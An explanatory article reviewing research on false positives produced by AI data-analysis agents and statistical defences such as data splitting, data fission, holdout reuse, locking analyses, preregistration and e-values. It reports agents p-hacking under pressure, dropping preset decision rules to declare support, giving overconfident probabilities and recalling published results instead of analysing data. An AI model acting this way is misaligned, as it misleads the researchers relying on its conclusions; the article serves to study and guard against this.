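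Under neutral instructions, Opus and Terra detected more real predictors than the test did, but they also accepted weaker evidence. For a fair comparison, Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false positives as each agent. When the test was calibrated on new simulated samples, the three commercial agents' detection rates were 3 to 10 percentage points lower than the test's. When it was calibrated on the samples the agents had analysed, their rates ranged from 1 point below the test's to 11 above. All these differences were within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the test, by 42 or 26 points depending on the calibration.

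The two calibrations disagree because the agents' null samples were unlucky. In 51% of the 80 samples used for the comparison, the best candidate looked significant before correction, against 39% in a much larger simulated set. Anyone running a null check can check for this by applying an ordinary test to the same datasets. The comparison also favoured the test because it examined every candidate for a simple linear link, which was the only kind of real effect in the data. An agent could gain little from being able to build more complex models.

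A reader can't judge a positive conclusion without knowing how often the agent reaches one when there is an effect and when there is none. Opus under neutral instructions did so 74% of the time when the strongest predictor was present and 34% of the time when there was none, a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio was about 7 for the Holm-adjusted test and about 16 for Opus with the 5% rule, although the last figure is based on only three false positives.

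The agents also gave a probability that their model would beat the mean, and these probabilities were too high. After positive conclusions, Opus gave an average probability of 59%, but its models beat the mean in 41% of cases. The corresponding figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen3-32B. The probabilities also added little information to the verdicts. In all 3,990 commercial runs without the 5% rule, the agent reached a positive conclusion exactly when its stated probability was at least 50%.

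### What changes the rate

The wording of the request can matter a great deal. Gunsilius and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 54 to 98% when they asked agents for a "compelling" finding. The agents corrected for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which tests to correct for after seeing the data.

A claim about earlier research can also shift an agent's conclusions. Liu gave the commercial agents the same 160 samples, some with a predictor and some without, and added a sentence saying either that prior research indicated a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work. Opus reached a positive conclusion in 61% of samples after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one, compared with 59% and 19% for Sol and 87% and 34% for Terra. The optimistic sentence also raised the rate of positive conclusions on samples without a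 predictor. This experiment used the flawed simulations with recurring sequences, but when Liu counted every affected Terra run against the hypothesis, Terra's difference was still 42 percentage points.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had many AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. They did this for three real datasets with four models, making 4,946 runs in total. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Others were told to look for supporting results, in the most extreme version by trying one specification after another. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. Calling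 the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference to that share.

An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the runs under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. The true answers are unknown in real data, so these figures measure how much instructions can shift an agent's conclusions, not how often those conclusions are wrong.

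A null check that looks only at estimates or p-values can miss steering that changes an agent's conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs for each agent and prompt. One prompt asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declared support in 18 of 20 runs with this prompt, compared with 2 without that request. OpenAI's Codex went from 3 runs to 5. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which was within the margin of error.

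Claude Code reached most of its new verdicts by leaving out the decision rule. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a rule fixed in the plan, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, but only 2 of 20 did under the confirmatory prompt. Twelve plans contained no decision rule, and at least ten of those runs declared support. To prevent this, a user can write the rule into the prompt and check that the conclusion applies it.

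In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether the same two products p-hack, meaning search for an analysis that gives a significant result. Miao and colleagues cite work showing that pressing agents for a result in one direction shifts their estimates only modestly, but a request worded to get around the models' safeguards can inflate them. Testing an agent with one polite prompt therefore can't rule out inflated results when a user rephrases the request.

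The studies conflict on whether a stated belief is enough to change an agent's conclusions when nobody asks for a particular result.

| Study | Models | Effect of a stated belief or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 235B | Modest |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Opposing conclusions |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | None detected |
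| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | None detected |
| Liu | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | 29 to 53 points, from a claim about prior research |

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the conflict. Liu's sentence reported earlier findings rather than an opinion, and such findings are a legitimate reason to expect a signal. Miao and colleagues' agents reported one model out of 100. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they searched. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents instead gave a verdict on everything they had run. That experiment was also small. Claude Code declared support in 5 runs with the stated belief and 2 without it, which is compatible with no effect but also with a rise of more than 30 percentage points.

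The choice of model may matter too, but newer models are not steadily more resistant, since the older models that Bertran and colleagues tested also responded little. None of these studies varied both the task and the model generation, so it is safest to run the null check with the beliefs and expectations that real users are likely to put in their prompts.

### Whether training helps

Some false positives come from a poor choice of test, not from searching. In one cancer-genomics task, GPT-5.4 identified extreme values in the data but still ran a linear regression, which gave a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant association.

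In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to avoid such mistakes. They generated 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers, including tasks with no effect. The models first imitated analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then practised with automatic rewards. Most of the reward depended on how close the reported p-value was to the correct one. Both were converted to z-scores (the number of standard errors from zero that would give that p-value), and this part of the reward was exp(−|z − z*|), where z* is the correct score. A model that reported 0.01 when the correct p-value was 0.05 received about 54% of this part.

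The researchers then tested the models on 425 tasks based on published studies and teaching materials. On the harder tasks, training raised the larger model's share of correct decisions from 51.5% to 65.8%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.4. The share of tasks with both a correct decision and an accurate p-value rose from 23.7% to 33.0%, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.4. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.4 still made more correct decisions (92.9% against 87.4%).

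Much of the improvement came from completing more of the analyses. Across all 425 tasks, the smaller model's operational failures fell from 43.5% to 8.5%, while its errors in choosing a method fell from 11.8% to 6.8%. Each task had a single hypothesis and a fixed 5% significance level, and the scores counted both missed effects and false positives as errors. The results therefore show that training can improve how a model carries out one test, but not that the trained model would report fewer false positives when free to search for effects. Testing that would require letting it search data that contain no effect.

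### What a null check cannot show

An agent that never reports an effect passes every null check. Sol came close to this under the 5% rule, with no false positives and a 6% detection rate. To measure power, meaning how often the agent finds a real effect, the user has to plant effects of known size in some of the datasets and keep the prompt the same.

Shuffling also removes some of the most important errors. In the version of the job-training trial where trained participants fill in the income form more completely, the error depends on who was actually trained. Shuffling the treatment column mixes trained and untrained participants in both groups, so the groups fill in the form equally well and the false income effect disappears. Because the check tests how the agent handles chance patterns and not whether the measurements are sound, the agent could pass it and still report the false effect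 from the real data.

The result applies only to the prompt and model that the user tested. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut Opus's false positive rate from 34% to 3%. Providers also sometimes update the model behind a fixed name without notice. Liu could access Sol and Terra only under undated names, so Liu reran the neutral condition on both.

Finally, an agent may recognise the data. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' analysts recalled the published result of the referee study instead of analysing the file. An agent that does this with a shuffled copy of a famous dataset will report an effect that shuffling has removed, and the check will count a false positive that searching didn't cause. Liu reduced the risk by removing the predictors' names, rescaling their values and sometimes reversing their signs. But disguised data don't show what the agent will do with a real series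 that it remembers, and Opus could recall some historical returns without using any tools.

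## Keeping the data that suggest a hypothesis apart from the data that test it

A null check can reveal a high false-positive rate but cannot lower it. The most dependable way to lower it is to separate the evidence the agent uses to form a hypothesis from the evidence used to test it. Methods for doing this differ in how much data they use up and what they assume.

### Splitting the records

The oldest method is data splitting, which the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces back at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. The user divides the records at random and gives the agent only one part. The agent explores that part without restriction, then hands over a hypothesis and a complete analysis for testing it. The user runs that analysis once on the other part.

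If the records are independent, chance patterns in the exploration part are unrelated to those in the test part. A sound 5% test on the test part then gives a false positive 5% of the time for any hypothesis the agent might have chosen, so the overall rate is also 5%. This holds even if the agent plots the exploration data, drops records from it, changes its mind or follows reasoning that nobody can reconstruct. Splitting the data is therefore well suited to language models.

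The main drawback of splitting the data is that the test has less power. Suppose a two-sided 5% test would have 80% power on all the data, so the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With half the records, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the effect is 1.98 standard errors from zero and the power falls to about 51%. The confidence interval also becomes 41% wider.

Splitting also weakens the search, because the agent has less data to search in. Suppose the job-training trial has a real effect of this size on one of its 20 outcomes. In half the data, the real effect is the most striking of the 20 only about 44% of the time, so splitting finds it in about 22% of trials. Testing all 20 outcomes on the full data, each at a level of 0.05/20, finds it in about 41%. Correcting for multiple tests is therefore better when the user can list the whole search in advance, and splitting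 is for searches that nobody can list. The loss from splitting varies with the problem. According to Vovk's *Data splitting with e-values*, Cox found splitting to be about 80% efficient in an idealized example.

*Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) describes an even split as the usual default, but the user can choose another. Keeping 70% of the records for the test raises its power from 51% to 65%, though the agent then has fewer records to explore. The agent can also submit several candidate hypotheses if the test corrects for their number.

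Another drawback is that the answer depends on the random split. If two analysts test the same hypothesis on different random halves of one dataset, each with 51% power, they will disagree about significance roughly a third of the time. Trying several splits and reporting one doesn't solve this, because choosing which split to report is a new selection, as *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) points out. The user should draw the split once and record the random seed before the agent starts. Vovk proposes replacing p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that analysts can average over many splits.

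### Splitting each measurement

Splitting the records doesn't work for some questions. Biologists often sort cells into groups by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the groups. If they form the groups using half the cells, the other half has no group labels, and assigning labels by gene activity would reuse the measurements that the test compares. Splitting also works badly when a few records carry most of the information, since they may all end up in the same part.

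An alternative is to split each measurement into two noisy versions. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) starts with a single number X from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance 1. The user draws independent noise Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, gives X + Z to the agent, and keeps X − Z for the test. Both versions have the same mean as X. Their covariance is Var(X) − Var(Z) = 1 − 1 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The agent can therefore search X + Z without limit and learn nothing about the noise in X − Z.

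Each version has variance 2, so each contains half the information in X. To divide the information unevenly, the user can use X + τZ and X − Z/τ, whose variances are 1 + τ² and 1 + 1/τ². With τ = 0.5, the first version gives the agent 80% of the information, and the second leaves 20% for the test.

In the job-training trial, X could be the estimated effect on an outcome divided by the estimate's standard error. The user would add noise to all 20 of these numbers, show the agent only the noisy versions, and test the chosen outcome with X − Z. The power for a given outcome is 51%, the same as with an even split of the records. The agent can't explore subgroups this way, because it never sees individual participants. For regression, however, *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) found that adding noise to the response variable can give substantially more power than splitting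 the records, and it works with any selection rule.

Data thinning extends the idea to other distributions. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) divides a measurement into independent parts that add up to the original and belong to the same family of distributions. For a count that follows a Poisson distribution, such as the number of molecules of a gene's RNA in a cell, the user assigns each molecule to one part or the other by coin flip. This doesn't work for a single yes-or-no answer, which can't be divided. Fission can still handle such answers by flipping some at random and giving the agent the altered set to explore. The test then uses the real answers and adjusts for what the altered set revealed.

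Both methods depend on knowing the distribution. If the true variance of X is 1 but the user believes it is 0.5 and adds noise Z with that variance, X + Z and X − Z have a correlation of 1/3, and some of the chance pattern that led the agent to its hypothesis reappears in the test. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is hard to avoid in the cell problem. The correct noise depends on the variance within each true group of cells, which nobody knows before finding the groups. Using the overall variance adds too much noise, because it includes differences between groups. The two versions are then correlated within a group, and when an algorithm wrongly splits one real group in two, the test reports false differences between the pieces. Splitting the records doesn't require knowing the distribution,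 so it is safer when the question allows it.

### A holdout that can answer more than once

A split normally allows only one round of testing, because if the agent sees the result and then proposes a new hypothesis, the held-out data have influenced that choice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of this problem. The data had 10,000 random variables and a random label, with 10,000 records for training and 10,000 held out. The simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training and held-out data, but 50% on fresh data.

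Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can examine the training data freely and may ask the program about any quantity that is an average over records, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each question, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added random noise, it returns the training figure.
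3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A confirmation reveals very little, since the analyst already has the training figure. Because corrections reveal more, the program adds noise and limits the number of corrections. The proof uses differential privacy, a data protection method that adds enough noise to make every answer nearly independent of any single record, so the analyst can't learn about individual records and fit their quirks. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the simulation with a threshold of 4 percentage points, the program's answers stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In a version where 20 variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

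In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them trigger corrections. But the theorem requires about 14 million held-out records to answer 100 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections. If the analyst had fixed the 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require about 415 records, and even a fresh set of 415 for each question would take only 41,500. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation used much less noise. At practical sizes, the evidence for Thresholdout therefore comes from simulations, not the guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses.

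Dwork and colleagues' other method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, and the reasoning behind it supports a simple procedure. Suppose the agent may submit up to 20 hypotheses, one after another. The user tests each on the same held-out data at a level of 0.05/20, replies "not significant" until one passes, and then stops. While every reply is the same, the agent learns nothing about the held-out data from the replies. It therefore submits the same sequence of hypotheses as it would have without them, and the chance of a false positive is at most 5%. If the user reported p-values instead, the agent could use them to choose later hypotheses, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

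### Locking each analysis before its outcomes appear

All of these methods withhold information from either the search or the test. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule called Lock Before Reveal that avoids most of this loss in randomised experiments. The user divides the participants into batches. The agent must fix its analysis of each batch before it sees that batch's treatment assignments and outcomes, which may then influence only the analysis of later batches.

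The agent in their study searches for ways to estimate the effect more precisely. It writes small programs that use records from before the treatment to compute facts about each participant, such as how many orders a customer placed in the previous 90 days. A regression uses these facts to predict outcomes, and better predictions give a narrower confidence interval.

In each round after the first, the agent proposes four new programs. The system fits its prediction models on earlier data and locks them. It then reveals the next batch and uses the locked models to compute a permanent score for each participant. After scoring, it uses the same batch's outcomes to check whether each new program would have improved the predictions. Programs that pass join the pool for the next batch. After ten batches, the estimated effect is the average of all the scores.

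This average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Let Y be a participant's outcome, and let m₁ and m₀ be the locked predictions with and without treatment. If a coin toss assigns the treatment, the score is m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) for a treated participant and m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) for an untreated one. Suppose someone would earn 12 with training and 10 without it, a true effect of 2, and the model predicts 9 in both cases. The score is 6 if the coin assigns training and −2 if it doesn't, which averages to 2. A perfect model would predict 12 and 10, and the score would be 2 either way. Better predictions reduce the noise, but even poor ones cause no bias as long as they don't depend on the coin toss.

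If the agent could pick a model after the toss, it could use the poor one when the participant is treated and the perfect one otherwise. The scores would then be 6 and 2, which average to 4, twice the true effect. Locking the model before the toss prevents this. Each batch's average is then correct in expectation, whatever the agent learned from earlier batches, so the overall average is too.

To measure false positives, He and colleagues took real outcomes from four prediction tasks and assigned a fictitious treatment at random. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments for a product team that believed the treatment worked.

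| Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|
| Ten rounds of search, all on the complete data | 11.1% |
| Ten rounds of search with locking | 6.8% |
| The model's first analysis, with no search | 7.5% |

Locking brought the false-positive rate back down to 6.8% (95% interval 5.9% to 7.8%), the level of an analysis without any search but still above 5%. That interval may be too narrow, because if the models analysed the same 240 random assignments, their errors are not independent, and an unlucky set of assignments could explain the excess. In a larger check with 2,000 new assignments, 94.9% to 95.0% of the intervals contained the true effect. When He and colleagues reran the programs from the locked runs on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model. The protection therefore came from the order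 of events, not from the programs.

Even without locking, the 11.1% rate is far below those Gunsilius and colleagues measured with agents that could choose among outcomes and participants. The agents here could change only the adjustment.

To compare the precision of locking and separate-data search, He and colleagues added a known effect to ten tasks. Separate-data search used three batches to choose programs and the other seven to estimate the effect. Averaged over the tasks, locking gave intervals 17 to 19% narrower, depending on the language model, which is about the improvement expected from 50% more participants. Most of this gain comes from using all ten batches to estimate the effect, since using only seven widens an interval by about 20%. The search made intervals only 3 to 6% narrower than the model's first program did, which also used all ten batches. On two of the ten tasks, the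 adjusted intervals were slightly wider than the unadjusted ones.

Cross-fitting also uses every record, by swapping the data used for choosing with the data used for testing. It had the right coverage in the larger check too, but He and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of widths, so it is unknown how much advantage locking has over this stronger alternative. Grosso and colleagues describe a related weakness of cross-fitting in particle physics. Models trained on overlapping data are not independent, so p-values from the pooled results stay slightly biased and need a further correction.

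Locking works only when the user knows the assignment probabilities and can reveal participants in batches. The question must also stay fixed, because an agent that switched from income to sleep after the fourth batch would be averaging effects on two different outcomes. The interval is valid only at a round chosen in advance, not at the first round that looks significant.

### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister publish their hypothesis, outcome measures, exclusions and analysis before collecting any data. They can then use all the data for the test, and readers can check the plan's date. But if the data already exist, nobody can tell whether the researcher, or an agent, tried the analysis before registering it. The plan also has to settle every choice that could change the conclusion, including which outcome to report and which decision rule to apply.

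The problem takes a new form when researchers use language models as measuring instruments, for instance to label thousands of texts. The researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, then register that prompt and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that the researcher develop the procedure on current models, register it along with rules that define which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it hasn't been released when the prompt is registered. The registration has to include the exact prompt and settings, how invalid answers will be handled, and eligibility rules precise enough for an outsider to apply.

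Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 11 prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. In one task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI; presumably none were. In the other, they judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The correct answer was the second day in about half of the pairs. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. These hacks failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also registered their own experiment, and six of seven hacks failed on the next model to appear. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

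The 73% for the diaries is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold was low. About 24% of all usable results for that task reached 53%, and a configuration that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other configuration. So most of these hacks were probably noise, which a new model removes as fresh data would. For the reviews, only about 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, which suggests that some prompts cause the same errors in successive models. Switching models can't protect against these errors. The new model is also tested on the same 100 texts, so an unrepresentative sample will skew every model's results.

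Waiting for a better model does not replace registration. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. Researchers can get around registration by privately registering many versions and publishing only the one that works, although registries try to detect near-duplicates.

### How the separation fails with AI

A split protects against confidence inflation only if the agent can't see the test data. An agent with access to a computer may open the held-out file, perhaps only because it is going through everything in a folder. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through a summary table, or because someone used all the records to fill in missing values or rescale columns before splitting them. Access logs reveal direct reading. Indirect leaks are harder to see, but if they matter, a null check of the whole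 procedure, including the preparation of the files, will give more than 5% false positives. The remedy is to split the raw data first, store the test part where the agent has no access, and run its finished program there, as Liu did.

Repeated use of the held-out data is more common and looks more innocent, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The warning sign is a held-out score that keeps rising while performance on new data does not, as in Hu and Tang's loops. The user should count every query, including those from earlier sessions and from other agents working on the same data. If one test is not enough, the gate described above controls the error rate, and the user can check the final result on a last untouched set.

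A random split also fails when related records land on both sides. Suppose the job-training programme was assigned by village, with 50 participants in each, and differences between villages account for only 5% of the variation in income. If the user puts 25 people from every village in each half, the chance differences between trained and untrained villages will have a correlation of about 0.57 across the two halves, when they should be uncorrelated. A chance finding by the agent will then tend to reappear in the test half. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) therefore advises splitting whole clusters. The same problem arises with several records from one patient, near-copies of a text, and neighbouring months. For monthly data, the user can test on a later period and leave a gap before it. A result that holds in the test half but disappears in new villages or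 later months suggests this problem, and a search for shared identifiers and near-duplicates can find it earlier.

Keeping the files separate doesn't help if the model's training data included the dataset or the published result, as it did for some models in the studies by Bertran and colleagues and by Liu. The leak can also be indirect. An agent may propose a hypothesis about a well-known survey because it has read papers based on that survey. Those papers used all the records, so no half of the survey is truly held out, even if the agent has never opened the file.

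Users can check whether a model has already seen a dataset by asking it, without supplying the data, what the dataset shows or how a partial row continues. They can also shuffle the data and see whether the agent still reports the published result. Correct recall proves exposure, but failure to recall doesn't rule it out, because a model may use information it can't recite. Disguising the data, as Liu did, makes recognition harder but not impossible. The strongest remedy is to test on data collected after the model's training ended, and to keep those data away from an agent that can search the web. Waiting for the next model, as Thomas and colleagues propose, can make this problem worse, because a newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, which may include the dataset or even the registration.

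## Combining evidence over many tests and many hypotheses

Held-out data support one trustworthy test of one hypothesis, but an agent can run thousands of tests. It may retest the same hypothesis on new data until a result is significant, or test thousands of hypotheses and report the few that pass. Both practices produce false positives even when each test is sound, and they need different corrections.

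### Evidence that can be multiplied

Suppose an agent tests a false hypothesis on fresh data up to five times and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. It reports a false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and with no limit on the number of tests it will eventually report one. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links this kind of peeking to the recent reproducibility crisis in science and offers e-values as one remedy.

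An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, with a mean of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, the payout reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, and a threshold of 1/α keeps it at or below α.

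The agent combines several tests by multiplying their e-values, which amounts to betting all its winnings on each new test. Suppose it holds 4 dollars after the first test. If it fixes the second test before seeing that test's data, the second e-value has a mean of at most 1 whatever happened before, so the agent can expect to hold at most 4 dollars afterwards. In symbols, E[e₁e₂] = E[e₁ · E[e₂ | first data]] ≤ E[e₁] ≤ 1, so the product is also an e-value.

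Choosing when to stop doesn't help the agent either, because no stopping rule makes an unprofitable game profitable on average. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) shows that the error bound holds even under the most aggressive rule, which is to continue until the product passes the threshold or the budget runs out.

If three tests give e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12, the product is 24, which is above the threshold of 20. An agent that drops the unfavorable 0.5 without disclosing it would report 48 instead. Both products pass the threshold, but if the last e-value had been 6, the omission would have changed the decision by raising the product from 12 to 24.

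Most statistical software produces p-values, which the formula e = κp^(κ−1) converts into e-values for any κ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 1/2 this is 1/(2√p), so the three e-values above correspond to p-values of about 0.016, 1 and 0.0017. The conversion is conservative, since a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. If an agent discards every converted e-value below 1, the mean contribution of each test under the null hypothesis rises from 1 to 1.25. After ten tests the product can have a mean of 9.3, which raises the upper bound on the false positive rate from 5% to 47%.

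Multiplying e-values is only safe if each test uses new data. Grosso and colleagues point out that e-values from tests that share data can be combined with a weighted average, which is still an e-value however the tests depend on one another. The average of 4, 0.5 and 12 is 5.5, far below the threshold. Even when multiplication is valid, the threshold can be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a 5% sequential test that falsely rejects only 3.2% of the time, and derives lower thresholds for cases where the analyst can calculate how the product behaves under the null hypothesis.

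### Agents that try to refute a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system of language-model agents around this method. They called it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. A user supplies a hypothesis in plain words, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system). POPPER then tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene does no such thing. Each round has five steps:

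1. A design agent proposes a test of something that should follow if the null hypothesis is true. It knows the earlier tests and their p-values, and it sees how the data tables are organised but not their contents.
2. The same agent criticises and revises its proposal.
3. Another language model, the relevance checker, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0, and the system discards proposals below a set score.
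4. An execution agent writes and runs code to carry out the test, and returns a p-value.
5. The system converts the p-value with the formula above and multiplies the result into a running product. It declares the hypothesis supported if the product reaches 1/α, and otherwise starts another round until it reaches a limit.

For ZAP70, the first test, for physical contact between proteins, gave a p-value of 1, so the product was 0.5. The second, for correlated gene activity across tissues, gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third failed to run. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047, and the researchers report a final product of 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. This figure fits the p-values only if the failed test was counted as another 0.5, which is a cautious choice.

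Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a 10% error rate on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science, and the results pool all six domains. The other collection contains hypotheses about which genes regulate two immune signals, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. Here the agents had 22 tables with about 85 million records, and the reference answers came from gene-editing experiments. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled columns of the data so that the hypotheses became false. The table gives percentages.

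| Method | False positives, six domains | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma | Power, six domains | Power, interleukin-2 | Power, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
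| Coding agent alone | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

POPPER kept its false-positive rate close to the 10% target. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, did not, because it assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. A coding agent working alone made few false claims but detected almost none of the real gene effects.

The researchers also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians on 18 interleukin-2 tasks, half of which had a true hypothesis. Slides by Jin (2025), in *POPPER*, give false-positive rates of 11.1% and 22.2% for the two sides, or one and two errors in nine tasks, and 66.7% power for both. POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the study was probably too small to detect one. With one error in nine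 tasks, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 0.3% to 48%.

### What the guarantee requires

The mathematical guarantee depends on conditions that the agents meet only approximately, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The most demanding condition is that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is also true. The second ZAP70 test probably breaks this condition. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes could be active in the same tissues because both are active in immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. The correlation would then be real, and more data would raise the e-value without limit even though the conclusion was wrong. The measured error rates are of little use in assessing this danger, because shuffling removes the misleading correlation along with any real effect.

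The relevance checker is supposed to catch tests whose null hypothesis is not implied by the main null hypothesis, and the table shows that it removes many false positives. But it is instructed to judge how strong the evidence would be and how closely the test relates to the proposed mechanism, and a test can be highly relevant without meeting the implication condition. The checker is also somewhat lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of 90 proposals as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers rated 77% that way. Of 128 failed runs, 17.2% involved a test that the main hypothesis did not imply, and 35.9% involved a misread p-value.

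Another condition is that the agents fix each test before seeing its data. POPPER's design agent does this, but its execution agent inspects the data, chooses a statistical test to suit them, and sometimes revises its approach after seeing a result. Suppose the execution agent tries two independent analyses in each round and keeps the smaller p-value. The mean e-value under the null hypothesis is then 4/3 instead of 1, and over five rounds the upper bound on false positives rises from 10% to 42%. Locking the analysis before revealing the data, as He and colleagues did, would prevent this.

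The p-values also have to be valid. Jin explains that POPPER has language models compute p-values because they were good at this but bad at producing e-values directly. But Miao and colleagues later found in *Fisher-R1* that agents make subtle errors even on well-defined testing tasks. POPPER's false-positive rate also depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, it was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 tasks, although the formula and threshold were the same.

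Later researchers have adopted the idea with reservations. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites POPPER as proof that agents can be made to attack a hypothesis instead of building a case for it, but objects that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases. The paper calls for agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations, the kind of experiment needed to explain the ZAP70 correlation. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, chose not to break their hypotheses into smaller ones, because they consider this valid only in experiments designed to falsify them.

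### How many reported findings are false

Suppose POPPER or any other judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, and a proposer gives it 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. With 80% power, the judge accepts 40 of the true ones. It also accepts 5% of the 950 false ones, or 47.5 on average. So about 54% of the accepted hypotheses are false, even though the judge's false-positive rate is still 5%. If half of the proposer's hypotheses were true, about 6% of the accepted ones would be false.

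E-values allow any number of looks at one hypothesis, but as Grosso and colleagues note, they do not correct for searching in many places. Corrections for that usually aim to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when nothing is reported.

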